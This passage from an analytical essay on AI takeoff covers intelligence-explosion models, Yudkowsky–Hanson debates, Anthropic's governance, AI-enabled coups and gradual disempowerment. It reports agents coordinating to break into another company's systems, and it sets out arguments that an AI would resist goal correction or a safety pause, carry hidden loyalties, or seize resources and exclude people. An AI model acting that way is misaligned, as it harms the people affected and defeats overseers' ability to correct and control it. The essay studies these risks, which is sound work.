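Chan and 21 colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also conclude that the gains are still below the threshold but are probably approaching it. They rely on the same calculation, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their estimates from three fields of AI suggest that once AI did all the research, each doubling of research effort would lead to 1.2 to 1.9 doublings in the number of AI researchers. Anything above 1 means progress accelerates. At those rates, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18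 months, unless something slowed it. The main possible obstacles are a shortage of computing power, tasks that AI can't do, and steps that simply take time.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait their turn. Or they might design experiments so well that they needed far fewer chips.

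Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this in an equation for the quality of algorithms, A:

dA/dt = θA^φ · F(K, L)^λ

F is the effective research effort a company gets from research computing, K, and labor, L. The parameter θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ measures whether existing progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

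The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor can replace computing. Suppose AIs can do everything human researchers do, and better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. If σ is above 1, the growing workforce can make up for the fixed supply of computing for experiments, and p is φ + λ. If σ is below 1, experiments limit progress however many researchers there are, and p is φ. An explosion would then require φ to be above 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible because a fixed team of humans could then have caused one without AI.

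The estimate of σ uses 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering different parts of 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period, so a company that could easily replace researchers with computing should have bought much more computing per employee.

Whitfill and Wu tried one version that counts raw computing power. Because a result from a small model may not hold for a big one, they also tried a version that counts how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. They repeated both with different samples and methods.

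| Data or method | σ for raw computing | σ for frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Adjusted using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

When computing is measured as raw computing power, labor appears to replace chips easily, so a software intelligence explosion looks possible. When it is measured in frontier-size experiments, labor can hardly replace chips. In that case, the main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is negative, which makes no sense in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With different computing prices, the raw-computing estimate falls below 1, where chips are a bottleneck, so Whitfill and Wu's statement that every check gave qualitatively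 similar results isn't quite true.

The data are also too poor to decide between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures on research computing for most companies and years, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training computing. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-size experiments constant, so the estimate for that version contains no real information about how companies traded experiments against staff, as Whitfill and Wu partly acknowledge. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

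Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If AIs become much better at this, computing power may stop being a serious bottleneck, but we can't tell from the 2014–2024 data whether they will.

### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Some research tasks may also remain too hard for AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models research as a range of tasks that all have to get done, with a fixed number of people and chips. AI can improve in what Tadepalli calls capability, by learning to do more of the tasks, and in efficiency, by doing more work per chip on the tasks it has already learned.

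A software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both have to be above 1. The computing power needed for a fixed result has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff have grown by a factor of about 2.4. The efficiency return is the ratio of the logarithms of these factors, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, and the capability return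 is 3.45.

Because all the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency return was too low in 37%, only the capability return in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and Tadepalli stresses that it isn't the probability that an explosion will happen. Small changes matter because the efficiency return is so close to 1. For example, if research inputs triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return drops from 1.07 to 0.84. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, and adding that bottleneck could only make explosions rarer.

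The simulations are more useful for showing what we need to measure. Knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. Knowing the exact growth rate of time horizons, which METR tracks, would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because capability already grows fast enough in most draws. At least in this model, METR's trend is therefore a poor guide to whether the loop can sustain itself.

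### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI companies improve their models in rounds. Staff and AIs design a new model, train it, and then use it to design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the "generation time" and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

If every round of improvement takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any particular date, however large the improvements are. Only finitely many rounds fit before that date, and each adds a finite amount. Capability could become infinite only if the rounds kept getting shorter, quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

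This greatly changes the earlier example with p = 2, where capability became infinite after a year. Suppose the same AI can use its improvements only once every three months.

| Months from now | Continuous improvement | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12 | infinite | 3.7 |
| 18 | – | 19 |
| 24 | – | about 3,200 |

Growth is still explosive in the ordinary sense, but it takes about a year longer. People could also examine four new models in the first year, each at most 60% better than the one before.

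Large training runs can currently take three months or more, so a takeoff within days would have to get most of its improvement in other ways. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds, but Ord expects such gains to run out soon if the model itself doesn't change. Companies can also keep improving an existing model with additional training, though nobody knows how much better that can make it.

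Ord thinks progress may well speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The current acceleration fits the start of this sequence, but it would also fit a temporary growth spurt. Ord shows that no finite record of growth can prove that an explosion will follow.

### A company that improves itself

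The thing improving in 2026 is an AI company's research operation, rather than a single mind or the world economy. At Anthropic, many copies of Claude write code and run experiments, people supervise them and choose what to pursue, and data centers train the next model. Anthropic's systems recorded more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August. Claude helps the company build a successor that replaces it, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a seed AI that would rewrite itself.

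The copies could still act as one for some purposes. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. The agents, which nobody had designed as a single system, set up a makeshift message board, coordinated their work and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

A better AI model also brings in more customers and investors, who pay for more chips, which help to train an even better model. Economists describe this feedback for whole economies, but it can run inside a single company while the rest of the economy barely changes. Cunningham and colleagues note that the output in their economic model can be either a country's GDP or one company's revenue.

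Yudkowsky was right that AI research could speed up before most other work, that an AI could be very useful for it while still lacking important human abilities, and that secrecy would matter. But he imagined a program that would need little help or hardware once it could improve itself. Using AI to improve AI still depends on thousands of employees and on chips worth tens of billions of dollars, and after more than a year of growing AI involvement, it has roughly doubled the speed of progress.

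The economy-wide picture is much better at explaining the dependence on suppliers, investors and large numbers of cooperating workers. It also fits with several companies accelerating at once, only months apart. It explains less well why the acceleration is so uneven. Besiroglu and Erdil expected many sectors to have to adapt together, but AI research is moving ahead of the other sectors.

The leading AI laboratories are surprisingly similar to UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company with self-improving tools, and investors now put enormous sums into them. Unlike UberTool, they sell their tools to almost anyone, including people who work for their rivals.

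Concentration therefore doesn't require a single self-improving mind. If one company's loop became self-sustaining and its methods stayed secret, that company could keep widening its lead over its rivals, even though thousands of employees and millions of AI copies were doing the work. The question from 2008 would then be how much of what each company learns stays inside it.

### Why the economy looks ordinary

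The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. That is fast for a rich country, but far slower than in Hanson's next growth mode, where the economy would double every few weeks or months. Part of the growth came from spending on the AI build-out, which is stronger evidence that companies expect AI to be valuable than that it already makes other businesses more productive. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% from a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, an increase at the low end of the range for the past two years.

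Many businesses have barely started to use AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau surveys, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

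AI could improve much faster than economic output grows, for several reasons. One is that the abilities that speed up AI research may be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI needs only the skills that make algorithms better. AI could become superhuman at writing and testing software while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating with a supplier, where success is harder to check. The loop would then accelerate without much effect on most of the economy.

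Even broadly capable AI takes time to spread. Firms have to reorganize their work, new medicines need trials, and new factories need permits and construction. Opposition can also slow AI companies. Local protests led developers to cancel at least 20 US data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

Growth figures also hide rapid change in small sectors, as Hanson noted about manufacturing. GDP misses some of the benefits too, because people often value a chatbot at much more than they pay for it.

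We should expect ordinary economic figures both in the last year before a hard takeoff and in the early years of a soft one. People sometimes take a large gap between AI's abilities and its economic effects as a sign that a hard takeoff is coming, because the economy would have no time to react before superintelligence arrived. But the same gap appears when a technology that can't improve itself spreads slowly. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganize around electric motors.

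Better evidence would come from inside the companies. If one company's progress kept accelerating while its staff and computing power stayed the same, its self-improvement loop would be sustaining itself. The leading companies are now adding staff and computing power so quickly that this is very hard to observe.

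## If one mind comes first, whose choices shape the outcome?

Suppose one company's AI does begin to sustain its own improvement and soon leaves every rival behind. It is tempting to conclude that the people who built it have decided the future. But that conclusion takes four steps, and each could fail:

1. The AI gains a lead that nobody else can close.
2. Its goals stay the same as it rewrites itself.
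3. It has enough power to act on those goals, whoever objects.
4. Its goals are ones that somebody chose.

The AI's lead, stable goals and power together put it in control. Its makers control the outcome only if they chose its goals, and they can easily give it a goal they didn't choose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of an AI trained to make people smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The programmers' decisions would have caused this, but none of them would have wanted it.

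Such a lead is far from certain, judging by the race in late 2026. Even if one AI gets it, the other steps need examining.

### The Gandhi pill

Yudkowsky uses Gandhi as an example to argue that goals would survive self-improvement. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows that he would kill people after taking it, and he doesn't want people to die. In general, an agent judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. An AI that stopped caring about a goal would usually achieve less of it, so an AI with that goal has a reason to refuse the change.

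The same reasoning applies to bad goals. A contented murderer would refuse a pill that would make him gentle. If the makers of a self-improving AI get its goals slightly wrong, the AI has a reason to stop them from correcting the mistake. The obvious remedy is to give the AI the right goals before it improves beyond human control, but Muehlhauser and Helm point out in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* that people find it difficult to specify what they want.

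The argument also assumes that the AI has fairly consistent goals and can predict how a change to its code will affect them. Yudkowsky claimed only that minds able to modify themselves precisely would tend to keep their goals. He warned in 2004 that other methods, such as directed evolution, could produce a self-improving system with no fixed goals. An AI's goals might therefore drift through many rounds of improvement until it became skilled enough to protect them, and the goals it had at that point would last.

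Its goals might also conflict. People often want things they would prefer not to want, and an AI trained on human writing could have similar conflicts. It might resolve them as it rewrote itself, but we can't predict from the Gandhi argument which goals it would keep.

These objections count more against the makers' control of the outcome than against the AI's. An AI whose goals have drifted can still be far ahead of everyone else and powerful enough to achieve those goals.

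The argument applies less directly to today's companies, where an AI helps to build a successor instead of rewriting itself. That AI would have a reason to pass its own goals on to the successor, whatever the developers wanted. But it would need to know how to give an AI particular goals, a problem people haven't solved.

### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky hoped that, if every step went well, the first AI to go far beyond human level would be a "Transition Guide", able to affect the world in ways that no person or group could. He expected it to have almost unlimited power and thought it could probably develop advanced nanotechnology.

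People fear concentrated power because humans tend to abuse it. Yudkowsky blamed this tendency on human evolution and saw no reason to expect it in minds in general. He therefore saw no good reason for the Transition Guide not to race to superintelligence and acquire as much material power as it could. But the AI would have to decide this for itself, and it might decide never to take the power.

An AI's freedom from human vices isn't very reassuring, as Yudkowsky later recognized. In his debate with Hanson, he argued that an AI that only wanted to make paperclips would, given the chance, seize all resources, including the atoms in human bodies. It would do this because a payoff of 1,000 is better than a payoff of 10, even if it didn't enjoy power.

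The Transition Guide would probably become what Yudkowsky called a "Sysop", a single operating system for the whole solar system. He developed the idea by asking what was missing from *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as software in independent communities. If each new superintelligence founded its own community, one of them would eventually attack the others. If the communities' defenses always held, nobody could rescue people whose community's rulers tortured them.

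A Sysop would prevent both. People could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried, for example, to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house, the Sysop would block the attempt. Yudkowsky compared this to a computer's "illegal operation" error. Everyone alive would get an equal share of the solar system, about one six-billionth at the time, and those who preferred to stay on Earth as ordinary humans could do so.

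This gives the AI nearly absolute physical power, but Yudkowsky didn't want its programmers to share it. In his design the AI, rather than its programmers, would decide whether there should be a Sysop, based on basic moral principles and the facts. If it found that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, it would support many independent civilizations instead.

### Keeping the programmers' mistakes out

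For this to work, the AI had to be able to overrule its programmers' mistakes without dismissing their intentions. Yudkowsky proposed that it should treat what they told it as evidence about the right goals, not as the definition of those goals. When a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects the spelling, the AI can learn that a message may differ from what its author meant. It would later learn that programmers can also get facts wrong and reason badly.

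Yudkowsky's most ambitious proposal, "causal validity semantics", applies the same idea to the AI's own design. The AI would trace its code back to the intentions that produced it and repair any errors introduced along the way, whether bugs or bad theories. If the programmers came to regret the whole design, the AI should understand that as a reason to rewrite itself.

That still leaves the programmers' personal opinions. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's morality to rest on what nearly all humans share, not on the beliefs and memories that make up an individual personality. He expected selfish preferences to largely cancel out when the AI combined everyone's, since each person favors someone different. Preferences for fairness would add up, like the light waves in a laser. In his example, one child wants a whole candy bar and another wants to split it equally. Giving the first child three-quarters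 isn't a fair compromise, because the equal split was already fair.

This works better for individual selfishness than for group loyalty. If a billion people want the same religion or nation to come first, their preferences reinforce each other. Yudkowsky expected such learned beliefs to stay out of the shared layer, but somebody has to tell the AI where that layer ends, and a programmer who chose a different boundary might get a different morality.

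Yudkowsky later said he considered everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete, but he kept the aim of stopping the programmers from deciding the future by themselves.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky next proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He calls this our "coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. CEV applies the same idea to harder questions. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had developed further together.

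The AI would act only where these improved wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on how many people held a wish and on how strong and settled it was. A firm preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

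CEV was meant only as a starting point. The AI would work out what humanity wanted it to become, and the answer might be a different AI, a constitution or nothing. This gave people a way out if the programmers had made a mistake. Yudkowsky thought that proposals to give an AI a short list of moral principles lacked this protection. An AI built only to keep people safe might do so by taking away their freedom.

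One of his stated motives was to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind". He thought programmers deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. But he admitted that they would still have a large effect, because they had to define the first version of "volition", and different definitions might lead to different final answers. They would also decide whether to consult humanity at all. CEV could greatly reduce their influence but not remove it.

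Nobody knows how to build such a system. Yudkowsky began revising the idea within two days of writing it down. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* entry says he considered the essay obsolete almost immediately, because he had confused a good starting point for an AI with a good world to live in. He also warned that discussing an AI's ideal goals was a distraction, because the designer's intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome" until someone solved the technical problem of giving an AI any chosen goal.

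### Three ways it could end

If one AI does come to dominate, the makers' intentions could matter in very different ways.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The makers get the good result they intended | The AI has the goals they chose, and they chose with everyone in mind | The Transition Guide |
| A few people get what they want at others' expense | The AI does what they want, and they use it for themselves | A leader seizes a government with obedient AIs |
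| Nobody gets what they intended | The AI has power but pursues goals that nobody chose | The solar system full of smiley faces |

In 2004 Yudkowsky thought the last outcome was by far the most likely, because anyone careless enough to choose foolish goals for an AI would probably also fail to make it follow them. He therefore worried less about villains than about incompetent amateurs, who would become numerous as computing power got cheaper.

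A method that makes an AI reliably pursue its developer's goals would make accidental goals less likely, but it would help selfish people as much as generous ones. People other than the developer could also benefit, since a government could take over the project or thieves could steal the model.

### Good behavior from a weak AI

In Yudkowsky's view, as Hanson summarized it in their debate, an AI's makers can learn little about its ultimate goals from how it behaves while it is well below human level. A weak AI with the goal of helping people and one with an entirely different goal may both follow instructions while people can switch them off. They would start to behave differently only when they had other options.

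Hanson asked whether the makers could slow the AI down near human level and examine it there. Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" feature was meant to allow something similar. In his example, a program that normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day would stop and call the programmers after 50,000 unreviewed improvements, and shut down at 51,000. But he thought a more mature AI might not accept the pause unless it agreed with the reasons.

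A slower takeoff helps because people can study many intermediate versions of the AI. If each new model behaves well in situations where it could gain by behaving badly, that is evidence about its values. But the makers can't safely test how an AI behaves when nobody is able to stop it, which is the behavior that would decide the outcome.

### A declaration of war

Other people might also refuse to let the project finish. In 2008 Hanson told Yudkowsky that announcing an AI meant to take over the world sounded like "a declaration of total war on the rest of the world". He saw little difference between the winner shooting everyone else and starving them.

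Hanson had defined total war as a fight in which each side treats every interaction as zero-sum and devotes all its resources to winning. Yudkowsky objected that this didn't describe him, since he was writing a computer program and cooperated with the world whenever he went to the supermarket. He added that an AI able to take over needn't harm anyone or even tell people how to live.

Hanson replied that the wording didn't matter. A person who steps on an ant may not be trying very hard, but the ant might well call it total war. If the person has underestimated the ant, things could go badly for both. So a project that says its AI will take over could provoke serious and pointless conflict in a world where AIs can't easily do so. But Hanson said he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he accepted Yudkowsky's assumptions.

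Hanson is right about how outsiders would react. They can't see the makers' motives, so an honest promise to benefit everyone looks much the same to them as a false one. Yudkowsky's advice from 2001 would have made this worse. He wanted any laboratory in the middle of a hard takeoff to call his institute's specialist, who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky feared the news might cause a worldwide panic. But a government that discovered the secret would have every reason to assume the makers meant harm.

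The objection is weaker if the takeoff is over before anyone notices. If it takes months or years, the makers need others to consent, or at least not to act, so the makers' choices alone don't settle the outcome.

### Who directs Anthropic?

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. If Anthropic's AI became far more capable than any other, the people with authority over the company would have the best chance of choosing that AI's goals.

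Anthropic identified those people when it filed to go public in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything shareholders decide |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
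| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | At most 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing the Class F vote. If most of them can't agree on how to cast that vote, it follows the split among Class A shareholders. So as few as four people could decide most shareholder votes. This power ends once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

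In October the trust had one empty seat and four members, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees' power to choose most of the board has no end date, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

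Investors get very little control for their money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale. The buyers included Google, which paid about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which paid about $1 billion. These two have influence as suppliers, because Anthropic depends on them for computing power.

About a dozen people therefore have the decisive votes at a company that might build the first self-improving AI. They can replace its managers and set its policies, but they can't make an AI adopt the goals they choose by voting. They may also have less control over speed than over managers and policies, because Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, is willing to slow the development of frontier AI only as part of an industry-wide effort.

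### AI-enabled coups

The people who control an AI might use it to take power long before it could rule by itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI removes an old protection against this. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AIs can do their jobs, a small group may no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

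Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three main dangers. Leaders could replace people, for instance in the armed forces, with AIs that are openly loyal to them. Someone inside a laboratory could give its AIs a secret loyalty, which the AIs then build into the systems they help to create. Or a few people could have access to much better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer systems. Heads of state, generals and company executives could all be in a position to try.

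The Gandhi argument implies that an AI secretly loyal to one person would have a reason to keep that loyalty and pass it on to its successors, which would help anyone plotting to seize power. But the plotters would be taking an enormous risk. They would have to trust AIs to carry out the seizure, and they could hardly ask many people to check what the AIs were doing. If the AIs had goals of their own, an attempted coup might put the AIs in control instead of the plotters.

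Thousands of copies of an ordinary model might be enough for a coup if they all obeyed the same people, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario requires a single superintelligent mind. The people staging the coup would need a large lead only in the abilities that matter for taking over a particular country.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, and that independent experts check models for hidden loyalties. They also want several institutions to share access to the most powerful systems. These measures would reduce the makers' power over the outcome, as Yudkowsky also intended, but they rely on other people to do this rather than the AI's own judgment.

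### A ban on self-improvement

Some US lawmakers want to stop anyone from building such an AI. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill has not become law.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's proposal, defines superintelligence much more broadly than most researchers do. An AI would qualify if it matched human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if developers could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies could not develop advanced AI further until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such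 as evading shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

The summary doesn't mention recursive self-improvement. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on the practice a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticizes the original bill because it would prohibit traits that AI already in use has.

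A ban on self-improvement could have the same problem. A ban on any AI that helps build better AI would prohibit much of what the leading laboratories do every day, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code. Anthropic found no fully autonomous work, so a ban only on research without any human involvement would prohibit nothing the company has reported. A useful ban would need a limit between these two, perhaps on how much of the research AIs may lead. Inspectors would then need access to the companies' internal records, which outsiders now see only in part.

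Such a ban is meant to prevent the decisive lead, so that nobody has to rely on the makers' intentions or the AI's goals. But if only the United States enforced it, a laboratory in another country might gain the lead instead. Sanders and Casar would therefore make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban, through international agreements and measures such as export controls.

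## If the change is economy-wide, does anyone steer it?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander argues that the speed of a takeoff affects who can control it. In a fast takeoff, whoever has the first AI would completely control the process. A sensible team could do everything right without lobbying any government, but it would have to prepare without any practice. In a slow takeoff, people would see the change coming and could test weaker AIs first. The outcome would depend mostly on political and economic competition among many actors. Alexander expects plenty of chances to influence that outcome but "no real locus of control".

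"Complete control" is too strong, because an AI's makers may fail to give it the goals they intended. A fast takeoff could also involve many rival firms, in which case no single party would control it either.

Even a slow takeoff could be quick by political standards. Alexander takes the idea of a slow takeoff from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A government elected at the start of those four years might be managing an economy twice as large by the next election.

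### Nine agents and two services

When nobody is in control, the outcome still follows from people's choices, but it may be one that none of them would have picked. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a small example. Nine AI agents each chose between two services, A and B, without seeing the others' choices. They all knew that A had recently completed a job.

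A had room for six requests and B for two, so the nine agents could complete eight jobs if two or three of them chose B. Choosing A was sensible for any one agent, but in some cases all nine did, which left B idle and three agents with nothing. If the agents had known the limits and each had chosen A with 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

These agents had identical instructions, so they were likely to make similar choices. People in a real economy differ more, and a crowded service can raise its price until some customers go elsewhere. But if companies let copies of a few AI models make many of their decisions, the economy could lose some of that variety.

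### Hanson's institutions

Near the end of his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson explained why he expects a world without anyone in charge to turn out fairly well. People already cooperate with billions of strangers for practical reasons. They dislike risk, they mostly disagree about who gets which resources, and fighting would destroy those resources. Institutions such as property rights also enforce deals that benefit both sides.

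Hanson would apply the same institutions to AI. He thinks a neighborhood should accept pit bulls only if their owners can pay for any injuries, and that AI developers should likewise have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for the harm their AIs might plausibly do. Insurers who feared large claims would test the AIs and slow development where necessary. Developers who feared that a rival would succeed first could swap shares with it, and common technical standards would help those who fell behind catch up.

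The AIs would also have a reason to respect the rules, because they would need institutions to settle their own conflicts peacefully, and an attack on human property would threaten the system that protected theirs. Hanson doesn't expect people to keep most of the world's income, because he thinks nobody would enforce a system that gave nearly everything to a few "ancients". But people would probably keep limited rights, for instance to land or sunlight, and even a tiny share of such an enormous economy would be plenty to live on.

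Nobody has to plan the whole transition for this to work. Each insurer considers only the claims it might have to pay, and each developer considers only its own shares. The arrangement is weakest in the worst case, because no insurer can pay for a catastrophe that also destroys the insurer.

### Could AIs leave people out?

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had defended the easier claim. Even if no AI outran the other AIs, he argued, AIs as a group could still outrun people, who would be in the same position as his example of a country where nobody can invest. AIs that didn't care about people would then gain by writing the "statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans" out of the system, and Yudkowsky thought they would find this trivially easy to coordinate.

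He also thought human trade depends on a sense of honor as well as institutions. Without it, he argued, the police might rob every bus they stopped, and the economy would have to spend vastly more on policing itself. AIs could manage without honor because they could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code, but these abilities would also help them agree to exclude people.

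Hanson answered that economists understand well how completely selfish creatures can cooperate. Such creatures would have to spend somewhat more on policing, but a global economy could survive. He thought AIs would find it "far from easy" to exterminate people and keep their institutions intact. He also asked why we should assume AIs would be completely selfish just because nobody had explicitly designed them to be friendly.

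The main question is whether AIs could take people's property without making their own less secure. The historical evidence for Hanson's view is limited. In the 19th century, the US government took land from Native Americans while its courts protected settlers' land titles. A line between people and machines would be at least as easy to draw. Retired people usually keep their savings although they no longer work, but workers have a reason to protect those savings because they hope to retire themselves, whereas AIs would not expect to become human. Hanson's argument is stronger if people and AIs own shares in the same companies, because canceling one group's shares could then make the other fear for its own.

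If Hanson is right, people would be safe, but they would not be in charge. He describes a future in which beliefs and values come from "a vast historical machine of impersonal competitive forces". Yudkowsky asked whether there was any change in values that Hanson would regard as a disaster. Hanson replied that he was describing the world as it is, whether or not he liked it.

### Gradual disempowerment

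In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain how people could lose their influence without any AI trying to seize power. They assume no sudden jump in AI's abilities. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people deliberately influence these systems by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need people to work in them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to overlook because we have never seen a society without it.

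Workers influence what the economy produces by spending their wages. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so companies mostly make what workers want to buy. If AIs do the work, most of the money that paid for labor no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to produce things for them.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that depends on its soldiers has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to oil-rich "rentier states", which can be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them.

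Culture has depended on people too, because ideas needed human followers to survive. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. If AIs produce and spread most of what people read and watch, an idea could do much more damage before it died out.

This can all happen without anyone wanting it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. A government that keeps people in charge of its defenses may fear a rival whose AIs react faster. If students expect AI to do a job soon, they have less reason to train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

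Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one system to correct another only shifts the burden. For example, if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people may grow richer through shares or public payments but have less and less say in what the economy does, which is close to Hanson's hopeful case. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AIs outbid them for land and energy. Property rights wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since someone who owns no land has to pay market rent.

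The argument is qualitative, and the comparison with oil states only partly supports it. Norway has earned a lot of money from oil and remained democratic, though it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Institutions built while people are still needed may therefore survive after people are no longer needed, at least for some decades.

### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one as technologically deterministic, meaning they treat technology as a force that develops largely by itself and reshapes society. He points out that their feedback loops always make matters worse. In his view, they depict a society that slides toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas real societies argue, organize and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which an invention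 opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

Jedlička also argues that people respond to expectations as well as events. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of superintelligence could cause a political upheaval before anyone builds it. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

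Recent events support Jedlička on this point. Local protests have already stopped data centers, and two members of Congress want to ban superintelligence before it exists. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and they expect companies to spend money on weakening it and AI-equipped police to break up protests early. They may underestimate the opposition, but Jedlička doesn't show that it would win.

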